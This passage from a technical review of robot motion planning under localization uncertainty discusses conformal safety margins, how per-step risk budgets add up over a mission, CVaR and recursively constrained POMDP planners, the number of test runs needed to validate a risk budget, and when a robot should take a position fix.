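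They generate 100 random planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem they compute ten plans with the inaccurate model, carry them out on the true system, and record the largest distance between a planned state and the actual one across all ten. For a 90 per cent guarantee they take the 91st smallest of the 100 distances, which is the same rank rule that the floating platform's software applies to its particles. They then widen every obstacle by that distance and shrink the goal by the same amount. Any planner can then solve the tightened problem with the inaccurate model.

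One test used a simulated vehicle that moves 5 to 20 per cent slower than its model predicts, and another used a quadrotor with random disturbances. On the quadrotor, 80 per cent of the returned plans succeeded when the target was 30 per cent, and all of them succeeded when it was 90 per cent. Plans made without the margin succeeded about 55 per cent of the time on the same problems. Higher targets widened the margin, so the planner found a plan less often.

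The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over planning problems and calibration sets, not for the particular problem the robot is facing. Suppose 90 per cent of a robot's jobs are on dry floors and 10 per cent on wet ones. A method that always succeeds on dry floors and always fails on wet ones still meets a 90 per cent guarantee.

The average also includes problems for which the planner returns no plan, so the theorem doesn't quite imply that at least 90 per cent of the returned plans will succeed, as Natraj and colleagues expect. If the planner finds plans for only 60 per cent of problems, and all the large deviations occur among those, as many as one in six returned plans could fail. In the tests, the failure rate stayed below the target. The theorem also requires calibrating on the worst of all possible plans, but the calibration uses the worst of ten.

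A conformal margin has an advantage over a filter's covariance because it is based on measured errors. It still depends on new jobs resembling the calibration jobs, so a margin calibrated on city streets would not have protected the robot in the tunnel.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from long recordings of real robots with an accurate external reference, scored in the tail of the error distribution, where the risk limits lie. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. Successive readings from one drive are not independent. In an example from Rønning and colleagues, 1,000 scans whose errors have a correlation of 0.99 from one to the next are equivalent to fewer than six independent scans.

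Such recordings would show whether a filter's overconfidence is stable. If the real errors were always about three times the reported ones, an engineer could multiply σ by three and keep using a risk budget. If the factor changed from place to place, no single correction would work, and a bound or a conformal margin measured in the same kind of place would be safer. The finding that a filter's settings largely determine its covariance suggests that the factor does change, at least for laser odometry.

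Recordings of the robot's largest errors would test whether assuming a bound is reasonable. A bound is realistic if those errors level off as the data grow, as they might for a robot that often passes known landmarks, but not if each new month of driving produces a larger error than any before.

A direct comparison of these methods is also missing. Tan and colleagues leave probabilistic methods out of their comparison because they treat the deterministic problem. A fuller comparison would run a belief barrier, a worst-case filter and a conformal margin on the same robot with the same sensors. It would include tests with a localization filter whose covariance is several times too small and with a few deliberately mismatched landmarks. It would have to count how often the robot arrives as well as how often it crashes, because a worst-case filter with a wide enough bound can avoid every collision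 by keeping the robot still.

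## What the risk budget covers

Even with a perfectly calibrated belief, what "99 per cent safe" means depends on the period it covers. ConstrainedZero's budget of 1 per cent applies to a whole task. In the light-dark test that Vahs and colleagues ran, a 1 per cent budget applies to the fifth of a second between two readings.

### How small risks add up

If a robot stays safe through each interval between readings with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the guarantee that Vahs and colleagues give for M intervals is (1 − δ)^M. At five readings a second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so 99 per cent per interval gives 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, for the whole run. For a one-minute run, the guarantee falls to about 5 per cent.

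| Test | Guarantee per interval | Guarantee for 50 intervals | Measured share of runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | 99% | 61% | 100% |
| Antenna | 99% | 61% | 98% |
| Room with bump sensor | 90% | 0.5% | up to 97% |

In the room with the bump sensor, the risk limit was 10 per cent per interval, because the robot's starting belief would have kept it from moving at all under a stricter one. The measured rates are much better than the guarantees because the filter is allowed to put 1 or 10 per cent of the particles at risk in every interval but rarely does. The robot is near a hazard for only part of the run, and the particles in danger are often the same ones from one interval to the next. A robot that had to work beside a hazard the whole time could do much worse.

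The guarantee also weakens if the sensor gives readings more often, even though the robot then knows more about its position. At ten readings a second, the guarantee for ten seconds would drop from 61 to 37 per cent, because there would be twice as many intervals.

To get a chosen mission guarantee, an engineer has to work backwards to the risk allowed in each interval:

```
risk per interval = 1 − (1 − mission risk)^(1/M)
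```

For a mission risk of 1 per cent and 50 intervals, the allowed risk per interval is 0.02 per cent, a fiftieth of the figure used in the light-dark test. Vahs and colleagues misprint the formula as 1 − (mission risk)^(1/M), which gives 8.8 per cent per interval. Using that value would guarantee only a 1 per cent chance of staying safe throughout the mission, instead of the intended 99 per cent.

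The conformal rule requires at least (1 − δ)/δ particles, which is 4,975 for a risk of 0.0002 per interval. The floating platform's 8,000 would be enough, but the filter could not ignore any of them. An hour-long mission with the same 1 per cent budget would require about 1.8 million particles.

Multiplying the guarantees is not always valid. Suppose a robot gets no useful readings and its belief consists of 100 equally likely positions. In each interval it makes a move that would cross a forbidden line from exactly one of those positions, a different one each time. The risk is 1 per cent in each interval and 50 per cent over 50 intervals, but the product formula gives 39.5 per cent.

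The product is valid if each interval's guarantee holds given that the robot has been safe so far. A filter could ensure this by deleting the particles that have already crossed the line. In the example, the second move would then carry a risk of 1 in 99, and the filter would have to reject it. Adding the risks is always valid, and planners do this when they allocate a risk budget along a Gaussian path. For a 1 per cent mission budget, the sum requires 4,999 particles and the product 4,975, so there is little reason to rely on the product.

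### Limits on average cost

Some planners, such as the tree searches of Jamgochian and colleagues, limit the average total cost of a task. A plan can meet this limit while doing very badly in some cases if it does well enough in others.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a rover that can go through either of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. The average cost must not exceed 5. The rover has a sensor that identifies the terrain correctly 80 per cent of the time:

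| Reading in tunnel A | Probability of the reading | Probability of rocks after it | Average cost of going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 50% | 80% | 8 |
| Clear | 50% | 20% | 2 |

The average over the two readings is exactly 5, so the rover may go through tunnel A whatever the sensor reading. In a simplified version of the problem, that plan earns 12 on average, compared with 10 for committing to tunnel B from the start. Under the optimal plan, the rover therefore drives into the rocks in half of all runs, although another option would keep it within the limit. Ho, Becker and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

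A limit on execution risk has the same loophole, because it averages over readings. A plan can meet a budget of 1 per cent even if the robot is certain to crash after a reading that turns up once in 200 runs.

Replanning after each reading doesn't solve the problem. Once the sensor reports rocks, a new plan with a limit of 5 rules out tunnel A, so the rover turns back. But it went to tunnel A only because the original plan was to go through it. In the simulations, the rover that replanned earned 6.12 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned by going straight to tunnel B.

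A similar exchange can happen between earlier and later parts of one run, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) points out for systems whose state is fully known. Suppose a trip has two legs and a limit of 5 on average total cost. The first leg costs 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. One plan takes a shortcut with an average cost of 6 on the second leg if the first leg cost nothing, and a zero-cost route otherwise. The overall average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, so the plan is allowed, although the shortcut alone exceeds the limit.

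Whether unused budget should carry over to later legs depends on what the budget limits. Carrying it over makes sense for battery charge, because a robot that used less than expected on the first leg has more left for the second. But if the budget limits the risk of hitting people, being lucky enough to hit nobody on the first leg doesn't justify taking a greater risk on the second.

### Imposing the limit again at every belief

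The remedy that Ho, Becker and colleagues propose is to apply the limit after every sequence of actions and readings that the plan could produce. The cost expected so far, plus the average cost still to come, must stay within the original limit. Put another way, the planner carries a remaining budget and updates it at each step:

```
remaining budget ← (remaining budget − expected cost of this step) / γ
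```

where γ is the discount factor. In the cave, no cost has arisen when the sensor reports rocks, so the remaining budget is still 5 and a cost of 8 is not allowed. The good outcome after the other reading can no longer make up for it.

Their algorithm builds a tree in which each node stores a belief and its remaining budget, and it discards actions whose future cost is too high. To certify what happens beyond the edge of the tree, it switches to a plan computed beforehand that keeps costs as low as possible. They compared it with a standard planner that applies the limit only at the start, and with the same planner rerun at every step. A violation is a run in which the remaining budget falls below zero:

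| Problem | Limit at start: violations | Reward | Limit at start, replanned: violations | Reward | Limit at every belief: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | 0% | −5.75 |
| Collecting rock samples | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 0% | 11.77 |
| Larger tunnel map | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.03 |

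The stricter rule reduces reward slightly in the rock-sampling problem and much more in the last one. All four problems are small enough to solve in advance, with up to five minutes of computing. The algorithm may never finish on some problems.

*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* applies the same idea to tree search while the robot is running. An ordinary dual method uses one penalty weight λ for the whole tree. A high λ restricts the search to cautious plans, while a low λ lets it explore plans that break the limit. The best plan may need a bold first move followed by caution, and no single weight guides the search to such a plan. The paper's method keeps a separate weight and remaining budget at each node, and starts each new node with its parent's weight.

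In a light-dark problem with a limit of 0.1 on average cost, the modified search reduced the share of runs that exceeded the limit from 10 to 2 per cent, with almost the same reward. It chose the largest safe first step towards the light, 5 units, 82 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the original search. In the tiger problem, violations fell from 59 to 27 per cent, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. The modified search brought no improvement in a problem about storing carbon dioxide underground, where the limit is zero, because one very high weight is enough for such a problem. The method still gives no guarantee if the search stops early.

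Both methods divide the budget by the discount factor γ at each step, so an unspent budget grows. With γ = 0.95, a robot that has incurred no cost has 2.8 times its original budget after 20 steps and 13 times after 50. Gan and Mandal avoid this problem by setting a new limit on the future cost from every point that a plan can reach. The limit depends only on the current state, so low costs early on do not raise it.

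Under their rule, a robot may need to remember its past to plan well. Suppose two doors lead into the same room, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. A robot that starts at the left door must incur no cost from then on, while one that starts at the right door may incur a cost of 1. A plan that depends only on the current room can never use the action, but one that remembers the door can use it when the robot started on the right, which is half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best plan without memory is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. With memory, their algorithm finds a nearly best plan in polynomial time, though the plan may exceed each limit by a small amount that the engineer chooses. The algorithm can summarise the past in two numbers, the average reward and the average cost that the rest of the plan has to produce.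 It assumes finitely many known states, so it does not apply directly to a robot that is unsure of its position.

### How bad a failure is

A chance constraint counts a scraped bumper and a fall down a stairwell as one failure each. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging over the worst share α of outcomes. Some barrier filters apply it to the robot's distance from a hazard.

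A trip can also break a chance constraint that each of its legs meets. Suppose each of two legs has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of a loss of 100. Each leg meets a limit of 1 per cent, but the whole trip has a risk of 1.6 per cent and breaks it. With α at 1 per cent, the CVaR is 80 for each leg and about 101 for the trip. The CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, so limiting the CVaR of each leg also limits the CVaR of the trip. Risk measures with this property and a few others are called coherent. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, prefer CVaR for this reason but describe it as complementary to chance constraints. A chance constraint keeps a robot out of particular places, while the CVaR of a total can combine obstacles with other concerns such as fuel.

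A planner also has to choose which quantity to take the worst share of. In January 2026, *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, by Pariente and Indelman, applied CVaR to the possible next beliefs, so each step of the search weighs the worst readings the robot might receive. In September, their *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* applied it to the states within the current belief and averaged over readings as usual. The second method changes only the cost function, so it works with existing planners.

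The two can rank plans in opposite ways. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot is in a place where its next action will cost 100, whatever it does. With α at 10 per cent, and ignoring discounting, the planners assign these costs:

| What the planner minimises | The robot never learns where it is | A perfect reading comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over next beliefs (January) | 1 | 10 |
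| CVaR over current states (September) | 10 | 1 |

The physical risk is the same in every cell. The September version makes it look smaller after the robot takes a reading, which in effect rewards localising. The January version makes it look larger, because one possible reading indicates a very high risk, so a robot could avoid taking a reading it cannot use.

In the September version, if the cost is either zero or a fixed penalty, its CVaR is the penalty multiplied by p/α, capped at the penalty, where p is the probability of danger. With α at 10 per cent, this equals the expected cost with a tenfold penalty as long as p is below 10 per cent. Above that, the CVaR stops rising, so a 10 per cent chance of a crash counts the same as a certain one. Neither planner sets a limit on risk, so both will accept any danger in return for enough progress.

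For the September paper, Pariente and Indelman added each version to two standard tree searches, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, the unconstrained forms of the searches that Vahs and colleagues used as rivals. They ran each planner 500 times on every problem:

| Search | Risk measure | Light-dark: obstacle hits per run | Pushing task: collisions per run | Pushing task: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFT-DPW | Average cost | 2.16 | 2.83 | 68% |
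| PFT-DPW | CVaR over next beliefs | 0.97 | 3.60 | 59% |
| PFT-DPW | CVaR over current states | 0.61 | 1.78 | 27% |
| POMCPOW | Average cost | 2.28 | 2.79 | 64% |
| POMCPOW | CVaR over next beliefs | 0.31 | 2.18 | 71% |
| POMCPOW | CVaR over current states | 0.45 | 1.66 | 33% |

In the pushing task, the robot has to move an object past an obstacle, so making progress also risks a collision. The most cautious planners gave up more often and still averaged more than 1.5 collisions per run. The clearest gain came in a pursuit game with zones that give a reward of +10 nine times out of ten and −90 otherwise. The average reward is zero, so planning by average cost does not steer the robot away from them. With POMCPOW, the robot spent 4.03 steps per run in these zones under average cost and 0.04 under the September measure.

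Both versions give bounds on the planner's estimation error. In the January bound, a factor of 1/α compounds at every step of the search. For ten steps with α at 10 per cent, the terms that depend on the horizon add up to about 1.2 billion, compared with 55 for a planner that minimises average cost. The real error need not be that large, but the bound is too loose to be useful at that setting. The September bound on search error does not depend on α. A separate bound, on how well the particles represent the belief, contains 1/α once. Even in the most favourable case, it requires about 7,900 particles for a ten-step plan at 95 per cent confidence, but the experiments used only 200.

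The planner in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, April 2026) uses CVaR as an actual limit. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm has to push a box into a slot in a bookcase. The arm knows its own position but not exactly where the slot is. Its estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm along each axis, and the box has 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, so an arm that aimed at the estimate would be too far to one side about 47 per cent of the time.

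The planner by Enwerem and colleagues takes the smallest safety margin over the next 0.6 seconds and requires its average over the worst 5 per cent of cases to be at least zero. This implies a 95 per cent chance of staying safe throughout that time. To extend the guarantee, they add up the risks of successive plans. The planner is meant to make a new plan every 50 milliseconds, so at the 95 per cent level the summed risk reaches 100 per cent after 20 plans, or one second, and the guarantee becomes meaningless. At the 90 per cent level this happens after half a second. The plans overlap, so the sum can count the same danger up to 12 times.

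In practice the planner replaces the limit with a penalty, which it estimates from 16 particles, so the worst 5 per cent is a single particle. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the limit. At the 95 per cent level the arm succeeded in 9 of 11 trials and never touched the bookcase, while at the 50 per cent level it succeeded in 6 and made contact in 3. With so few trials, a difference of 3 contacts to none would arise by chance about one time in five. Even at the strictest setting the smallest reported margin was −23 mm, so the absence of contact does not show that the limit held. Each plan took about 1.2 seconds to compute, 24 times too long for the real arm.

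### How many test runs a budget needs

An engineer can check a mission budget directly by running the robot many times and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, the engineer needs enough runs without a failure that 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05, and the smallest such n is 299. If one run fails, the total needed rises to 473, and if two fail, to 628. A budget of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

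Most of the tests described so far are much smaller:

| Result | Highest true failure rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 11 runs (arm at the 95% level) | 24% |
| 0 failures in 20 runs (drone in the corridor) | 14% |
| 0 failures in 100 runs (goal-seeking, localising and barrier programs combined, light-dark) | 3.0% |
| 1 failure in 100 runs (ConstrainedZero, light-dark) | 4.7% |
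| 2 failures in 100 runs (goal-seeking, localising and barrier programs combined, antenna) | 6.2% |

The drone's risk budget was 5 per cent, and confirming it would have taken 59 flights without a failure, if each flight counts as one trial.

A robot has to be much safer than its budget to be likely to pass a test of 299 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the budget, it passes only 22 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, it still fails the test about a quarter of the time. The engineer also has to finalise the design before testing starts, because if ten successive versions are tested and all have a true rate of 1 per cent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

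The length of the runs also matters. After 299 clean runs of ten seconds, an engineer can say that the risk in ten seconds is below 1 per cent. An hour contains 360 such periods, so at 1 per cent each, the risk over the hour could be as high as 97 per cent. Showing that an hour-long mission meets a 1 per cent budget takes about 300 hours of operation without a failure, whether the engineer runs 299 full missions or more than 100,000 independent ten-second pieces.

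## What caution costs while the robot localises

A stricter risk budget makes a robot localise more often, and every position fix takes time, distance or power. In the 4 m corridor, suppose the robot gets a fix at the entrance that is accurate to 0.2 m, a variance of 0.04 m². Wheel slip then adds 0.05 m² of sideways variance for every metre it drives. With a 1 per cent budget split equally between the walls, σ may grow to 0.78 m, a variance of 0.603 m², so the robot needs its next fix after

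```
(0.603 − 0.04) / 0.05 = 11.3 m
```

The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Risk budget | Distance between fixes | Fixes in a 100 m corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.8 m | 4 |
| 5% | 20.0 m | 5 |
| 1% | 11.3 m | 9 |
| 0.1% | 6.6 m | 16 |
| 0.01% | 4.5 m | 23 |

Tightening the risk budget from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires only about 1.7 times as many fixes. The width of the corridor matters much more. With a 1 per cent budget, the robot can travel 11.3 m between fixes in a corridor 4 m wide, but only 2.2 m in one 2 m wide. Steering matters too, because the distance in the 4 m corridor falls to 6.0 m if the robot's estimated position is 0.5 m off the centre line.

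A perfect position sensor would add only 0.8 m to the 11.3 m between fixes, whereas halving the slip would double that distance. All these figures limit the risk at each moment, so keeping the risk over the whole corridor to 1 per cent would require fixes closer together.

### Choosing when to take a fix

In the corridor, every place is equally good for a fix, but a submersible must surface to use GPS, and surfacing in a shipping lane could end in a collision. Williams, Torshizi and Tokekar (2024), in *When to Localize?*, give such a vehicle a path to follow and look for the plan that uses the fewest fixes while keeping the probability of failure below 10 per cent. At each step the vehicle either moves to the next waypoint or surfaces. The planner chooses between these actions using the constrained tree search that Lee and colleagues published in 2018, simulating 2,000 futures of up to eight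 steps from a belief represented by 1,000 particles.

They compared the constrained search with fixed schedules that surface after every one, two or three moves, and with POMCP, the ordinary tree search, which treats failure only as a penalty. The fixed schedules ignore the map, so they surface in the shipping lanes on the two maps that have them. Neither search failed by surfacing in a lane, but both sometimes hit underwater obstacles or left the map. POMCP generally failed in these ways at least four times as often as the constrained search.

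That gap does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two searches also used different penalties. The penalty for failing was 10 points in POMCP and 100 in the constrained search, while the penalty for surfacing was 5 in POMCP and 3 in the constrained search. Williams and colleagues report that no other settings got POMCP to the goal on every map. The comparison is better evidence that a risk limit is hard to express as a penalty.

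On a map with two shipping lanes close together in a tunnel, the constrained search exceeded its limit on average. The robot surfaced before the first lane and after the second, and made at least 12 moves in between without a position fix. Part of the reason may be that the search looks only eight steps ahead, so it cannot simulate that whole stretch from its start.

The search also took about 20 seconds per decision. Shek, Torshizi and colleagues (2024), in a second paper titled *When to Localize?*, trained a policy in advance that decides in at most 20 milliseconds. It receives two numbers from a particle filter, the predicted probability of a collision and the distance to the goal, and keeps a memory of earlier steps. In training, each fix carries a one-point penalty. A weight on failures rises when the policy breaks the risk limit and falls when the policy stays within it, as in the dual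 methods for tree search.

The tests used two maps that were not in the policy's training set, with paths at least 50 grid cells long and a robot that drifts sideways on one move in five. On the Chesapeake map, the policy reached the goal in 57 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for the next best planner, and took 19.7 position fixes on average. On the St Thomas map, it reached the goal in 61 per cent of runs, against 29 per cent, and took 22.4 fixes. A policy trained with a fixed penalty for collisions took only 4.8 fixes on the first map and 2.6 on the second, and did about as well as surfacing after every second move.

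These success rates are low because the allowed failure rate was 40 per cent. On the Chesapeake map the policy failed in 43 per cent of runs, slightly over the limit, though 100 runs are too few to distinguish 43 per cent from 40 per cent.

One of the methods the learned policy beat is the rule many engineers would try first, which is to take a fix whenever the predicted collision probability passes a threshold. This rule acts late because the filter computes that probability by counting the particles that have already hit something. The learned policy spread its fixes more evenly along the path and took more of them near obstacles. When Shek and colleagues made the fixes noisier, the success rate hardly changed, which fits the corridor calculation.

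### Detours

Many robots cannot get a position fix where they are and have to travel to a place where they can. How much distance this adds depends on how many landmarks there are. When Mundane and colleagues gave their drone plenty of phone masts, loosening the cap on its position variance from 3 to 15 m² changed the average path length only slightly. With few masts there was usually no path, so a strict limit may add almost no distance to one mission and rule out another.

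Zhang, Bartholomew and colleagues (2026), in *CONSORT*, study a vehicle without GPS that has to arrive with its uncertainty below a limit. The goal is 600 to 900 m away, and the landmarks are 280 to 430 m to the side of the direct line. Suppose the direct line is 750 m long and the only landmark is 350 m to the side of its midpoint. The vehicle can sense a landmark from about 100 m, so it has to travel about 900 m, a fifth more than the direct line.

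Their planner sends a second vehicle towards the landmark to get a position fix. This helper shares its position when the two vehicles are within about 300 m of each other, so the main vehicle can take a more direct route. They tightened the uncertainty limit in steps on 50 random layouts. When the limit was half the uncertainty that a lone vehicle would have on arrival with no limit, the planner solved 80 per cent of the layouts. The best of four other planners solved 54 per cent, with paths of similar length.

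The helper makes most of the detour, but the main vehicle still travels some extra distance. On one 1,700 m course, a tighter limit made the main vehicle add a turn before the goal to give its helper time to reach a second landmark.

### Sensing energy

A robot with several sensors can also save power by switching some off. Puthumanaillam, Penumarti and colleagues (2025) built a planner, described in *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion*, that decides which of a small surface vessel's five sensors to power. The sensors include a laser scanner, cameras and GPS.

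The planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that generates a path by removing noise from a random starting point. It takes in an image of the belief, a map, the goal and a list of the sensors that are on. For each point on the path it also gives a variance, which serves as a forecast of the position error. The training data include 16 replays of each drive with different sensors on, so the network can learn how the error depends on them. A small second network chooses the sensors. It is trained to use as little power as possible while keeping the average of the worst 5 per cent of the forecast errors below 2 m.

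They tested the vessel over 50 laps on a lake that was not in the training data:

| How the vessel chose its sensors | Goals reached | Collisions | Average number on | Sensing energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | 100% | 0.5% | 5.0 | 100% |
| Learned choice | 97.9% | 0.9% | 2.1 | 42% |
| Largest expected information gain | 89.9% | 6.1% | 2.7 | 50% |
| Hand-tuned rules | 47.3% | 22.3% | 3.2 | 61% |
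| Two at random | 29.1% | 30.1% | 2.0 | 39% |

The learned choice of sensors used less than half the energy, but it missed about 2 per cent of the goals and nearly doubled a low collision rate. Two randomly chosen sensors used almost as little energy but failed most of the time, so the saving depends on having the right sensors on in each place. In open water the vessel used only its motion sensor, with a predicted error of 1.85 m. Between a fountain and a buoy it turned on the laser scanner and the night camera, and the predicted error fell to 0.45 m.

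The real error near the obstacles was 0.46 m, almost exactly as forecast. In open water it reached the limit of 2.0 m, slightly more than forecast. Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn that the forecasts may be too low when the training data do not cover the weather, lighting or sensor fault. In one test they disabled the laser scanner half a minute before the vessel reached a narrow passage. The forecast rose from 0.6 to 1.8 m, and the vessel switched on both cameras and a water-quality probe, which brought the forecast down to 0.8 m.

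### Localising on the way

A robot that has to localise can do it all before heading for the goal or do some of it on the way. The layered system of Vahs and colleagues has a setting for this, the amount η by which the localising score has to fall at each reading. They varied it in the simulated room where the robot can localise only by bumping into walls, with 100 runs for each value:

| Rule | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Average path |
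|---|---|---|---|
| Localise fully, then go | 95% | 97% | 7.5 m |
| η = 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.2 m |
| η = 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.1 m |
| η = 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.2 m |
| η = 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.1 m |

Lowering η from 1 to 0.4 shortens the path by 40 per cent, because the robot can skip an out-of-the-way bump and use a wall nearer the goal. It also drives farther while unsure of its position, and the number of runs that enter a forbidden area rises from 3 to 12 in 100. The robot saves roughly 30 m of travel for each extra run that enters one. An engineer could accept that trade-off for a flower bed but not for a stairwell.

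At η = 0.1 the robot often puts off localising until it is too late. Its score starts at about 80, so the theory guarantees only that it will localise within about 800 readings on average, but each run ends after 50. The average of 3.1 m also makes this setting look better than it is, because it excludes failed runs, including those in which the robot ran out of time.

ConstrainedZero paid a similar price on its light-dark problem, where meeting the budget halved its return.

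### Robots that stay safe and never arrive

At worst, caution keeps the robot from ever finishing its task. In the antenna problem, the robot with a barrier filter but no localising program stayed safe but almost never reached its destination.

A robot can stall when it has to move to get the reading it needs to move safely. Suppose its belief covers a 10 m stretch evenly, a forbidden area begins at the right-hand end, and the robot has to go 0.5 m to the right before its sensor picks anything up. That move would put 5 per cent of the belief in the forbidden area. With a 1 per cent risk budget, the filter stops the robot after 0.1 m. It gets no readings there, so its belief never narrows and the filter never lets it go further.

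Vahs and colleagues loosened the limit to 10 per cent in the room with the bump sensor because of this problem. In the example above, a 10 per cent budget lets the robot move 1 m, which is enough. They kept the looser limit for the whole run. An engineer could instead loosen it only until the first fix, while the robot has no other way forward, and then tighten it.

Robots that know roughly where they are can stall for a different reason. If an obstacle lies directly between the robot and its goal, the filter slows the robot to a stop without steering it left or right. *BIG-CBF* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a program above the filter that picks one of six manoeuvres twice a second: head for the goal, pass on the left or right, sidestep left or right, or wait. The program simulates 1.5 seconds of each manoeuvre and penalises those that would stop the robot or make the filter intervene.

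The robot did not collide in any of the 3,600 simulated runs, since every method used the same filter. With the filter alone, it reached the goal in 69 per cent of runs, but in none of those with several fixed obstacles. With the manoeuvre program above the filter, it reached the goal in 99.8 per cent of all runs. A real wheeled robot reached the goal in 7 of 15 runs with the filter alone and in all 15 with the program added.

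When the program allowed for uncertainty in choosing the manoeuvre, as well as in the filter, the average simulated run took 11.7 seconds, compared with 11.2 when it used a fixed margin. But the filter was active in 9 per cent of control steps instead of 16. None of the six manoeuvres is a trip to a better sensing spot, so this program would not free the robot in the antenna problem. Such a trip would be simple to add, but 1.5 seconds of simulation would rarely be long enough to show its benefit.

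### Dual control

Control theorists have studied the choice between doing a task and learning what the task requires since 1961, when Feldbaum published a theory of dual control. A command that moves a system towards its target can also reveal something unknown about the system.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) gives the standard definition of a dual control effect. A command has one if it can change the spread of the belief about a hidden quantity, or the entropy of that belief when the quantity is a category. If the motion is linear and the sensor is equally accurate everywhere, the covariance of a Kalman filter is the same whatever the robot does, so no command has a dual effect and a detour won't help the robot localise. In the light-dark problem, the sensor's accuracy depends on position, so almost every command has a dual effect.

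Explicit methods add to the objective a term that rewards learning, with a weight that the engineer has to choose. Implicit methods instead plan with the beliefs that future readings would produce, so the system gathers information only as far as that improves the expected result. They need far more computing, because the plan has to branch on what the system might learn.

Hu and Fisac limit computation by branching for only the first few steps. In one of their examples, a self-driving car does not know which lane a human driver prefers or how attentive the driver is. Its planner branches on the driver's possible reactions for two steps, then assumes for four more that it learns nothing else. The car tests the driver only when the information would help it.

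Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, published in October 2025, use a different rule. Their quadrotor explores only when it has a plan that it can show to be safe, affordable and informative. What it does not know is a set of model parameters, such as its air drag. They assume that it always knows its position exactly. At each decision, the planner does the following:

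1. It computes a backup plan to the goal that is safe for every drag value still possible.
2. It computes manoeuvres lasting 2, 4, 6 seconds and so on that should reveal a lot about the drag, each ending back on the backup plan.
3. It discards every manoeuvre that would be unsafe for some possible drag value, or would push the cost of the whole mission over a set budget.
4. It predicts how much each remaining manoeuvre would narrow the range of drag values and flies the best one, with a preference for short ones. If none remains, it follows the backup plan.

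The cost combines control effort with distance from the goal, and the budget was 110 per cent of the first backup plan's cost. In simulation, a six-second manoeuvre narrowed the range of possible drag values by 88 per cent, and the mission's cost was 82.5 per cent of the backup plan's. With two unknown drag coefficients, it was 81.3 per cent. Better drag estimates let the quadrotor fly with smaller margins, which reduced the cost by more than the manoeuvres added.

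The rule checks that a manoeuvre will narrow the uncertainty and stay within the budget, but not whether this will improve the rest of the mission. Naveed and colleagues leave that link for future work. The quadrotor could therefore use its whole margin to learn a coefficient that hardly affects its route. The predicted gain also assumes that the quadrotor flies exactly as planned.

### Whether to ask for localisation

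An engineer can set a risk limit and let the robot localise as needed to stay within it, or give the robot a separate rule for localising. A separate rule can waste a lot of effort. Suppose the 4 m corridor opens into a hall 20 m wide. A rule that σ must never exceed 0.78 m, which suits the corridor, would make the robot take a fix every 11.3 m in the hall as well. The 1 per cent risk limit would let it drive 300 m between fixes there, because the walls are much farther away.

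Relying on the risk limit can also force the robot to backtrack. By the end of those 300 m, σ has grown to almost 3.9 m, and the robot cannot enter the next corridor. If the last landmark is 200 m behind, it has to drive back that far. A planner that simulated the whole trip would have taken a position fix while passing the landmark, but a safety filter or a search only a few steps deep would not. The submersible in the tunnel had a similar problem.

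A risk limit therefore leads a robot to localise only if the planner also has a goal and plans far enough ahead to include both the fix and its benefit. Without a goal, a robot with little drift can satisfy the limit by standing still. Han and colleagues' planner made its detours to localise without an explicit instruction to do so, but it optimised the whole task at once and used a Gaussian belief, which keeps the computation for such long plans manageable.

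A robot that localises explicitly doesn't need to plan nearly as far ahead while it runs, which is why the score learned by Vahs and colleagues succeeded where short searches failed. But someone has to choose how strongly the robot should favour localising. In the bump-sensor room, changing η from 1 to 0.4 quadrupled the number of unsafe runs. Khass and colleagues' mapping robot likewise lost time when the fixed penalty for not looking was too low or too high.

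The most promising approach is to use explicit knowledge to propose trips to landmarks, then choose among them using a risk limit and the cost of the whole task. ROP-RAS3's search already decides which of the designer's landmarks to visit, but it has no risk limit. The gatekeeper rule provides the missing part by checking safety and cost before the robot commits to exploring.

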